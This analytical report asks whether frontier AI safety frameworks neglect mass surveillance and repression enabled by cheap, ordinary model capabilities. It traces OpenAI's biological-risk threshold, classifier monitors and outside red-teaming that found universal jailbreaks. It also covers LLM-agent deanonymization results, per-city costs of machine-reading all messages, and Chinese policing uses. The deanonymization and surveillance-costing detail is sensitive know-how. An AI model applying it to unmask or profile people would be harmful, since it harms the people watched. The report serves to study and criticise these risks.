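# Do frontier safety frameworks neglect harms from ordinary AI capabilities used at scale?

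## What frontier safety frameworks are and which harms are at issue

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it applies when a model has them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea.

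Most of these documents concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts or improves itself without human direction. But a government that wants to monitor its whole population or identify its critics may need only software that transcribes calls, translates messages and matches records, all of which widely available models can already do. Whether the frameworks neglect such harms depends partly on how they work and partly on what counts as neglect.

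### The if-then structure

A framework centres on a conditional promise. Karnofsky (2024), in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, gives its general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment if necessary. A company can turn this promise into something its staff can act on in five steps.

The company starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, by what route, and where along that route an AI model would make a difference. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires added safeguards or a halt. Nine of the twelve published policies have such thresholds, by METR's count. The company then runs evaluations to test whether a particular model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company builds safeguards and tests those as well.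 Finally, it decides whether to deploy the model, given the risk that remains with the safeguards working. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the limit applied in this decision a "residual risk threshold". The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

One attraction of the conditional form is that companies can make the same promise even if they disagree about when a danger, such as a model that can help terrorists, will arise. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that setting a trigger in advance keeps developers from paying for safeguards too early or building them too late. The form rests on the assumption that danger comes with a new ability, so that a company can release a model without special precautions until the model reaches a certain point in its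 development.

### OpenAI's "High" biological threshold, from start to finish

OpenAI has published enough about biological weapons for an outsider to follow one threshold through every step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help must go beyond what that person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The level above, "Critical", covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process without human intervention.

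In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web, runs code and completes tasks for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI rated High for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the launch, gives the details.

For the threat model, OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts to map how someone might acquire and use a known virus. They marked the steps where failure would stop or badly slow an attacker and where AI could help most. The main pathway was the one in the threshold, a novice with a known threat. The experts persuaded OpenAI to also guard against a second pathway, in which the model helps people who already have expertise. They also concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months, and much of the later design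 is based on that conclusion.

The evaluations used a version of the model without its usual refusals, since refusals would hide what it could do. The results were mixed:

- On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent beat the average human score of 40%, but so did every other model in the comparison, including the much older GPT-4o.
- On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, it did better than the 80th-percentile PhD expert (63%) and worse than the experts' consensus answers (80%).
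- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it was the best of the models and still fell short of the median among 19 PhD scientists, which was 42%.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten questions that call for a thorough literature search and that OpenAI's earlier model o3 typically got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3.

Seven invited experts also spent three to five hours each with the agent. They thought it could substantially help graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but they found mistakes in its advice that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

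OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. It treated the launch as High anyway, as a precaution, reasoning that several recent improvements that each looked minor could together have pushed the model over. Applying the threshold was a judgment call, which the framework allows for, since the decision does not rest on test scores alone.

The High level then triggered the safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed practical help on topics relevant to both medicine and weapons. It also added two automated monitors. A fast classifier flags anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model decides whether the user may see the answer. In testing, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult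 set. OpenAI also bans users who look for such material and may report them to the police in extreme cases.

Outside testers attacked these defences before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks, which work across many dangerous requests, and OpenAI patched all seven. OpenAI also ran a trial in which people without a biosafety background took two timed quizzes on making dangerous agents, one with ordinary search tools and one with ChatGPT agent. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one threat and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, so it is decent evidence against one but does not rule out a modest effect.

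An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and the launch went ahead. Under the framework, the panel only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

OpenAI's models have since climbed this scale. In May 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity, a first for its Instant line. In August, after a security incident and early signs that its next model might be Critical in cybersecurity, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes that slowdown and acknowledges that the company needs a broader approach than its current framework. According to OpenAI's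 *Safety overview* (2026), that next model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September with stronger protections and was the first that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. Outside testing also still changes what the company ships. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused one class of dangerous request when its outer filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time.

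A capability threshold can therefore set off months of expert work, delay training, and give outsiders something specific to check. Whatever companies do about surveillance should be compared with that.

### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version before the end of the year. The UK government set out the same practice, under the name "responsible capability scaling", ahead of its AI Safety Summit that autumn. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (UK government, 2023) gave the example of a threshold set at a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. Fraud is a much more ordinary harm than most of those the companies later chose to cover. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks saying when severe risks would be "deemed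 intolerable", and four more joined later. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would not develop or deploy a model. Since January 2026, a Californian law, SB 53, has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for comparable risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices correspond to these rules, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

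In February 2026, while the law was becoming stricter, Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It argued that a company that stops alone only lets less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first rather negative about the change but came round to it, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred candour about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Existing safeguards stayed in place. Still, the change is relevant to the complaint that surveillance gets weaker commitments than bioweapons, since the commitments on bioweapons are themselves less absolute than they used to sound.

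### Ordinary capabilities, surveillance and repression

An ordinary capability is something that widely available models can already do, such as transcribing, translating, summarising, classifying or matching records. Some writers call these capabilities "mundane". A single use of one is rarely alarming. A hospital can transcribe consultations with the same software that a security service uses on intercepted calls. Any danger depends on who uses the model, what data they use it on, how many people it is used on, and what the consequences are for those people.

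In a small example from the ChatGPT agent report, OpenAI tested the agent on questions about publicly available facts concerning individual people, and it answered 94% correctly. The score appears in a section on factual errors, where high accuracy is desirable, but the same accuracy would also help someone compile files on a few hundred thousand citizens.

Three terms for what such a person might be doing tend to run together.

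Mass surveillance is the monitoring of a whole population or a large group without grounds to suspect the individuals being monitored. Until 2015, for example, the US National Security Agency collected bulk records of Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when, and for how long. It had no reason to suspect the vast majority of these people, but wanted the records available in case it needed them later.

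Population monitoring tracks what a population does or thinks as a whole, and need not single anyone out. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google used phone location data to publish regional figures on how much visits to shops, parks and workplaces had risen or fallen. Health officials found such figures useful. The figures named nobody, but the underlying data was about individuals, so a single decision to break it down more finely can turn monitoring into surveillance.

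Automated repression is the use of AI to find, rank or punish people for dissent, belief or group membership. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used a data system that gathers information on residents, most of them Uyghurs and other Muslims, and flags some for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's mobile app in 2019 and found that the grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and avoiding the front door. Officers questioned the people the system flagged, some of whom ended up in detention camps.

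A state can conduct mass surveillance without repression if it collects everything but punishes nobody for their opinions. It can also automate the repression of one small group without watching everybody else. The combination is frightening because the state can use surveillance to list the people it wants to repress.

All three cases predate current language models. This complicates any claim about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools or other available models already make possible. The added risk isn't necessarily small, because a state that already collects the data may lack only the staff to read it.

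The cases also differ from the biological example in who does the harm. The attacker in OpenAI's threat model is a malicious user whom the company can refuse, monitor and ban. In Washington and Xinjiang, a government agency did the harm, acting under what it took to be lawful authority. Such an agency may well have a paid contract with the AI company.

### Three meanings of "neglect"

Someone who says that the frameworks neglect these harms could mean that the harms fall outside the frameworks' scope, which readers can check in the documents. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm in terms of deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and it is hard to see how a loss of political freedom would count under that definition. But leaving a harm out of scope is not in itself a fault, because the companies present the frameworks as an extra layer for a few extreme risks, on top of broader policies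 for everything else.

A more serious charge is that the companies handle the harms elsewhere but with weaker commitments. In 2025, OpenAI openly moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and into its rules on model behaviour and product use. It seems to have treated privacy similarly in the ChatGPT agent report. OpenAI trained the agent not to dig up personal data that people would expect to stay private, and in testing the agent correctly refused 98.5% of the time. This is a real safeguard with a respectable score, but the report gives it one row of a table, describes no threat model or outside attackers, and does not make the launch depend on the figure. Whether that counts as neglect depends on how serious the harm is and whether stricter treatment would help.

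The most serious version of the claim is that no framework, usage policy, contract or law makes anyone responsible for preventing these harms. Open-weight models are an obvious place to look for such a gap, because anyone can download the parameters and run them without the developer's oversight. An account ban would not stop a government ministry that runs the model on its own servers.

The rest of this report tests all three charges. Each needs different evidence, and one may be true of a company while another is false. The frameworks themselves provide nearly all the evidence needed to test the charge about scope. Judging whether commitments elsewhere are weaker requires comparing what usage policies, government contracts and bioweapons safeguards would each actually stop. Showing that nobody handles a harm also requires checking the laws.

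## How ordinary AI capabilities add up to mass surveillance

To watch a whole population, a government has to collect data, link each record to a person, read and interpret the records, score people by how much attention they deserve, and act on the scores. People once had to do all of this, and no government had enough staff to cover everyone. Phones and computers removed most of the cost of collecting data. Language models have now removed most of the cost of reading it and much of the cost of linking it to people. They have helped less with scoring, where error is a bigger obstacle than expense, and least with acting on the scores, which still mostly takes police officers.

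### Collecting the data

Following one person used to be expensive. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what it cost American federal agents to track a suspect by different methods, based on an FBI agent's pay of about $50 an hour. Following a car covertly takes five cars and costs $275 an hour, including running costs. If agents hide a radio beeper in the suspect's car, two of them can follow it in one vehicle for about $105 an hour. A GPS tracker needs nobody on duty once agents have installed it, so over 28 days it costs 36 cents an hour. The cheapest phone company charged police $30 a month to report a phone's location, or 4 cents an hour.

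The title refers to a joke by Justice Samuel Alito in a 2012 Supreme Court case about GPS tracking. He wrote that the eighteenth-century equivalent would have been a very tiny constable who hid in the suspect's coach for four weeks. He argued that the best protection of privacy before computers was practical, because long surveillance cost so much that police rarely attempted it. Bankston and Soltani wanted the law to replace that protection as it disappeared. They proposed that a technique that makes surveillance ten times cheaper should count as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy, though they conceded that the factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary.

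Phones, apps and websites now log where people go and what they read, and brokers sell the data. Two American civil-liberties groups list some of the buyers in a court filing, ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from phones in the United States. Other military customers bought location data from a firm whose code was in a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. Agencies also intercept data. According to press reports from early 2014, the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting nearly 200 million text messages a day.

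None of this needed a language model. AI affects collection mainly by giving governments more reason to store calls and video, since a machine can go through them.

### Linking records to people

The location data on sale often has no names in it, and neither does a year of posts under a pseudonym. Identifying the person behind such a record is called deanonymization, and it can take only a few details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites older findings that the combination of zip code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of Americans, and that four points in place and time single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile-phone records. But the matching needed either tidy data that a program could compare field by field or an investigator with hours to spend on one target. Most pseudonymous writers were safe because nobody would spend that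 much time identifying them.

Language models started to change this by making ordinary prose usable. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that models could infer people's location, occupation and income with high accuracy from what they wrote online. It also observed that the models were not necessarily better at this than people. A skilled investigator would have picked up the same clues, but far more slowly and at greater cost.

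Someone who knows a pseudonymous user's occupation and home town still has to find their name. AutoProfiler, a profiling system built by Du and colleagues in 2025, extracted sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with a reported accuracy of 85–92%, but the researchers searched LinkedIn, the professional networking site, by hand to find the accounts' owners. Lermen and colleagues automated both steps. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave each edited summary to a language-model agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and otherwise gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes.

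The team also tried the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI, partly redacted to hide their identities. Among 33 who talked about their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine. The researchers had to judge those matches by hand and say they can't fully verify them.

A security service may instead start with a list of known people and search many accounts for theirs. The researchers tested this with 987 LinkedIn profiles and a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised each account, a search picked out the accounts most like a given profile, and stronger models chose one of them or gave no answer. When the researchers set the system so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the people. An older method, adapted from one that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviews, found 0.1%.

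The researchers also project that in a much larger pool, at a looser setting where 90% of its answers are right, the system would still find about 45% of people among a million accounts. They extrapolated this from smaller pools, so I would not rely on the exact number.

People who link their forum account to their CV are also not trying very hard to hide, and the researchers accept that success rates would probably be lower for people who try harder. They mention another study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. The evidence that models can identify people is strong for those who write a lot about themselves but considerably weaker for careful dissidents.

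Based on their experiments, the researchers also doubt that AI companies could reliably block this kind of use, because it consists of summarising profiles, searching and ranking, and each request looks harmless. OpenAI's monitors for biological risks, by contrast, can look for a recognisable subject.

### Reading everyone's messages

Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of obtaining a suspect's location, not the cost of reviewing it afterwards. For a whole population's messages, review would be nearly all of the cost, because someone who copies 200 million texts a day still has to read them to know what is in them.

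The cost of having a model read them is a multiplication:

people × messages per person × tokens per message × price per token

AI companies bill text by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word. If each person in a city of 1 million sends 40 messages a day, at 50 tokens a message, the city sends 40 million messages a day, or 2 billion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model can read all of them for $200 a day.

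Human readers who spent ten seconds on each message would need about 111,000 hours a day to cover one city, which would take nearly 14,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, they would cost about $5.6 million a day, or 28,000 times as much as the model. A government could hire cheaper readers, but even at $1 an hour they would cost more than 500 times as much as the model.

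The $0.10 price is what Google charges for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and Google halves it for work submitted in bulk. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026), a price tracker, listed the same rate in October for GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's best models cost far more. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million tokens. Both companies also charge for the text a model writes, so the bill depends on how much output the government wants. The table shows the daily cost for the same city, first for reading alone and then with a ten-token verdict on every message.

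| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Reading only | With a short verdict on each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, bulk rate | $0.05 / $0.20 | $100 | $180 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $200 | $400 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $600 | $1,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

These estimates leave out the cost of storage, engineers, the instructions sent with each request, and obtaining the messages. They also treat each message separately, but a text that reads "same place, bring the others" means little on its own. If the model reread each person's last 30 days of messages every day, the $200 would become $6,000, which is still about half a cent per person.

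Processing speech costs more than processing text. Google bills audio at 25 tokens a second in some of its models, and charges $0.30 per million audio tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If that token rate applies to Flash-Lite, processing ten minutes of calls per person in the city would cost about $4,500 a day.

Video is the exception. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that using AI to watch every security camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens. That would be a noticeable expense even for a government. The estimate also depends on the government having access to every camera.

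Patel expects the bill to fall quickly because he reckons that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper each year. Recent prices partly support this. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens, three weeks after launching it. GPT-6 Luna then launched at half that price. But Google's small models have become more expensive with each generation, rising from $0.10 to $0.25 to $0.30. They have presumably improved too, so Patel could be right about a fixed level of ability even though the lowest list price has barely moved. Whether he is right hardly matters for text, where the bill would fall from $200 to $20, but it determines whether watching all the video is affordable.

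Low-cost AI analysis also changes what officials can ask. Security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) that people can now ask questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers. He says AI enables mass spying just as computers and networks enabled mass surveillance.

Much of the interpretation involves inferring things that people never wrote or said. In Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University says that language models can infer personality traits and likely political orientation. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, adds that location data can show that someone has been talking to a lawyer or a reporter. A human analyst could work that out for one person in an afternoon,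 but few people would have justified that much time.

### Scoring people when targets are rare

Before language models, police could screen a large population only with crude rules, such as lists of words or suspicious purchases. Subtler judgments required an officer who knew the case. A language model can check everyone in the data against any criterion an official can put into a sentence, such as "seems sympathetic to the strike". The accuracy of the resulting list of people depends heavily on how rare the targets are.

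Suppose that 100 people in the city of a million are planning an attack, and that the government has a system that detects 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. The system will find 99 of the 100 plotters, but it will also flag 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Of the 10,098 people flagged, fewer than one in a hundred is a plotter.

More generally, if π is the share of the population who are targets, T the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

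πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is tiny too. For even half the flags in this example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. If another system with the same accuracy checked the 10,098 people and its errors were independent, about 98 plotters and 100 innocent people would remain. But two models that read the same messages will tend to misread the same sarcasm. The example also covers only a single day. If the system ran daily and its errors fell on people at random, it would have flagged half the city within ten weeks. More likely, it would keep flagging many of the same people, so fewer residents would be affected, but the harm to those flagged repeatedly would be much greater.

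Lermen and colleagues used a slightly longer version of this formula to see how their own method performs when matches are rare. They found that if matches are as rare as the plotters, at one in 10,000 accounts, the method can still find about 9% of them with 90% of its answers right. It achieves this by giving an answer only when its confidence is very high. At those rates, the government would catch nine plotters, miss 91, and accuse one innocent person.

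I think this result is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested for false alarms on 5,000 accounts that had no match. When true matches are as rare as assumed here, a single false alarm in that test would have meant that at most a third of the reported matches were correct, so the 90% figure must come from a setting that produced none. That figure requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, which a test on 5,000 accounts can't establish.

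A court could not accept the longer list of 10,098 as proof of guilt, because it must judge each person separately and the flag alone gives about a 1% chance that a person is guilty. Convicting everyone on the list would imprison 101 innocent people for every plotter. Police could treat the flags as leads, but nearly all of the ten thousand leads would be worthless. Police also sometimes trust a machine's match more than they should. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition misidentified them.

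A repressive state may find the same list useful. It may care more about missing one organiser than about questioning a hundred innocent people, and it can question people, cancel their passports or have them fired without proving anything. The mistakes may even help it, because if nobody can tell what gets a person flagged, people will stay away from anything that might.

Such a state also tends to look for something much more common than a terrorist plot. Suppose it wants to find everyone who privately disapproves of the government, and that this is 5% of the city, or 50,000 people. The same system would find 49,500 of them and wrongly flag 9,500 others, so 84% of the list would be correct. The share is this high because there are many more critics than terrorists. There is reason to be wary when a government justifies mass surveillance as a way to find terrorists, because a system that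 is nearly useless for that can be rather good at finding critics.

### Acting on the result

Lesser penalties are easier to automate than arrests, which require officers, vehicles and cells that a language model can't supply. If software already controls who can renew a permit or board a train, giving it a list of people to refuse takes almost no work.

More worryingly, automation could remove the people who might refuse orders. Governments have always needed many officials to cooperate, and sometimes officials don't. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives the example of East German border guards who did not shoot at people trying to cross the Berlin Wall on the night it fell in 1989. The guards had no clear orders, so this was not quite a refusal, but they were armed and facing a crowd. He argues that the state already has a monopoly on violence and that AI would also give it extremely obedient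 staff. A government that no longer needed its officials' cooperation might also be much harder to remove.

The claim that AI will replace soldiers and police is a bold forecast. Patel expects AI, including robot soldiers, to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years. For clerks, the conclusion already follows from the staffing numbers. Reading the city's messages by hand would have taken 14,000 people, all of whom would have known what the government was doing, whereas using a model takes a small technical team.

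Clerks who work on a surveillance programme can expose it, even if they may seldom bring down a government by refusing to read what it collects. The public learned that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk because one contractor, Edward Snowden, told journalists. A programme that needs fewer people has fewer who might expose it.

This argument has some weaknesses. Repressive governments have usually found enough willing clerks, so replacing them with AI may change less than it seems. And if a government rents its model from an AI company, the company may notice what the government is doing, or the model may refuse to help. Patel would like AI systems to have a robust sense of morality for this reason, though he admits that what some people consider virtue, others will consider misalignment.

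Neither check would work against a government that runs an open-weight model and trains the refusals out of it. Patel expects that by 2028 open models will be as capable at mass surveillance as the best closed models of early 2027. A government would not need to wait until 2028 to use an open model for the text-reading in the cost model.

### When a better model matters

Many individuals could afford $200 a day, but they don't have 40 million messages or a police force, and a better model would not give them these. A government that can order phone companies to hand over their records is better placed to carry out mass surveillance with a mediocre model than an outsider is with the best one. If people encrypt their messages and the government can't get the text from the sender or the recipient, the low cost of reading messages with a model doesn't help it.

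A rough comparison from an experiment by Lermen and colleagues suggests that the amount of data available about a person matters more than how long the model reasons. The experiment tried to match people's posts in the largest film forum on Reddit, a discussion site, with their posts in other film forums there. When 90% of its matches were correct, the system found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Letting the model reason for longer raised the overall share of people found only from 5.2% to 8.5%.

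Surveillance is hard to address with a framework that assesses what a model can do, because a hospital and a security service can use the same cheap model, and no test of the model will distinguish the two uses.

It also makes the marginal risk hard to determine, because the result depends on the baseline. A cheap model adds an enormous amount of surveillance capacity compared with human readers, but none compared with the next cheap model, since a government that loses access to one can use another. If OpenAI measured help with surveillance against the tools available in 2021, as it does for help with biological weapons, today's small models might well look like a large increase in risk.

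More capable models would still make surveillance more effective. They should cope better with slang, irony and coded language, and with languages that have little written training material. They can also carry out a whole investigation, as the agent did when it searched the web for the Hacker News users. A government wouldn't need to use them on everyone. If GPT-6 Luna read all of the city's messages and passed 1% of them to GPT-6 Astra, the second reading would add only about $200 a day to the cost.

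Better models help most when few mistakes are acceptable. In the LinkedIn experiment, when 99% of answers had to be right, searching for similar accounts without any reasoning found 4.4% of people. Adding a model that reasoned briefly raised this to 36.0%, and longer reasoning to 45.1%. When only 90% of answers had to be right, the longer reasoning made no real difference (54.2% against 55.0%). So a government that has to justify each accusation in court has good reason to want the strongest model available, while one that doesn't mind accusing the wrong people can manage with a much weaker one.

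## What is known about AI in surveillance and repression so far

The best evidence that AI strengthens a repressive government concerns face recognition in China in the 2010s, before language models were able to read people's messages. Chinese police forces, prosecutors and censors have since installed language models, but there is little evidence on what difference this has made. Closed frontier models such as ChatGPT, which run only on servers their developer controls, appear to have helped mostly with office work, for people whose surveillance tools ran on other systems.

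### Face recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy face-recognition software, and whether the software then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and matched them with government purchasing records for each prefecture, the level of local government below the province. The records included 28,023 contracts between security agencies and face-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

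Police bought more face recognition software and high-resolution cameras after unrest. When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest (a standard deviation measures how much figures typically vary), its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter. A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

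Whether the software works is harder to test. Police buy it where they have trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused protests. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which influences whether people protest and which no police force controls. An algorithm chose the combinations of conditions that best predicted unrest, and the researchers then estimated a model of this form:

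unrest = a × (protest-prone weather) + b × (protest-prone weather × police face recognition) + other terms

The same weather produced less unrest where the police had more face recognition. With everything measured in standard deviations, the weather's effect on unrest was 0.92, and one standard deviation more face recognition reduced that effect by 0.23, or about a quarter. The reduction was more than half with a combined measure of face recognition and cameras, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

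The researchers also found no clear effect on unrest from face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks. That makes it less likely that well-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

Allowing for sampling error, the reduction of a quarter could be anything from almost nothing to about a half. The police also chose how much software to buy, so other things the same forces did could explain part of the effect, although the result barely changed when the researchers accounted for police hiring. The unrest figures come from news reports, which China censors. The researchers argue that censors have mostly left local unrest alone, and they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

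The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won a police contract after a period of unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

The system that flagged Xinjiang residents for avoiding their front doors is called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that connects officers to it. Human Rights Watch then spent 14 months reverse-engineering the app with Cure53, a German security company, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy*. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is unusually solid evidence because it rests on the police's own software rather than on leaked accounts or official boasts. It shows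 what the authorities told officers to look for in a region where, by Human Rights Watch's count, 13 million Turkic Muslims lived under heightened repression.

Much of this surveillance needed hardly any AI. Face-recognition cameras and compulsory phone apps supplied some of the data, but once a government has combined its records, an ordinary database can flag high electricity use.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that glitches in early versions of the platform led it to wrongly class some people as high-risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question.

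The app reveals the instructions, but outsiders can't learn from it how many flagged people ended up in camps, or how many of those people the police would have detained anyway. The second number matters more for judging the software's effect, and the Chinese government is unlikely to publish either one.

### Language models in Chinese policing, courts and censorship

Ryan and colleagues work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that the Australian government set up. They searched Chinese procurement documents, police announcements, company filings and job advertisements for uses of AI between 2023 and 2025.

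Ryan and colleagues found many police forces that said they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city for purposes ranging from traffic to policing. That month, the police of Weiyuan, a county in the north-western province of Gansu, said that their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Ryan and colleagues judge that such uses of generative AI are still at a fairly early stage.

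Much of the known use of AI in surveillance and repression relies on narrow image recognition. In 2023, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district commissioned a platform that takes in 2,300 video sources and raises an alarm when a crowd gathers. The document describing the platform includes no criteria for which crowds should trigger the alarm.

Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in 2025. Their case-handling system can recommend whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the model would pursue, or who prefers probation where it recommends prison, must give reasons and submit a form for approval, so leniency takes more work than following the model. In an older system that Shanghai prosecutors use, defendants learn the recommendation but not how the software reached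 it. Chinese courts already convict 99.7% of defendants, so the model can hardly raise the conviction rate, but it could lengthen sentences or let prosecutors handle more people. Anhui province says that its system cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50–70%.

AI has taken over much of the work of censorship. Chinese law makes internet companies police their own users, and Baidu and Tencent sell smaller companies software that screens text, images and video, partly with Baidu's language models. The software removes clear violations within seconds, but people still review satire, coded language and subjects that have only just become sensitive. Ryan and colleagues read about 100 advertisements for reviewer jobs and found that most offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (roughly $420 to $840). Many also asked reviewers to report the software's mistakes so that engineers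 could improve it.

AI surveillance works less well in languages with few speakers. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean too poorly to monitor communication in them well, and companies see little profit in improving them. The state is trying to fill this gap through a laboratory that the education ministry set up in Beijing in 2023. The laboratory builds models for all four languages, and its stated aim is a platform that monitors public opinion, gives early warnings and supports decisions.

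Most of this evidence consists of what officials and vendors say about themselves. Ryan and colleagues, who did not check the claims in detail, point out that both groups have reason to exaggerate. A county police force that has announced a DeepSeek platform may be using it to track suspects, to draft speeches or hardly at all. The documents are better evidence of what the authorities want, and they are fairly consistent about that.

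### What banned accounts asked ChatGPT for

OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned provide evidence on the same subject from outside China. *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of users, probably in China, who were promoting a tool for monitoring social media abroad. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two more proposed tools, one of them for tracking Uyghurs' travel, and *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a fourth. The table shows what the users wanted and what they got.

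| Date of report | Tool the users described | What ChatGPT supplied | Did the tool run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An assistant that searches X, Facebook, Telegram and other sites for calls to protest about human rights in China | Sales pitches and fixes to code | Unknown; the pitches claimed that its findings went to embassies and intelligence agents |
| October 2025 | A "probe" that scans social media for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content | Promotional material and project plans | OpenAI could not verify any government use |
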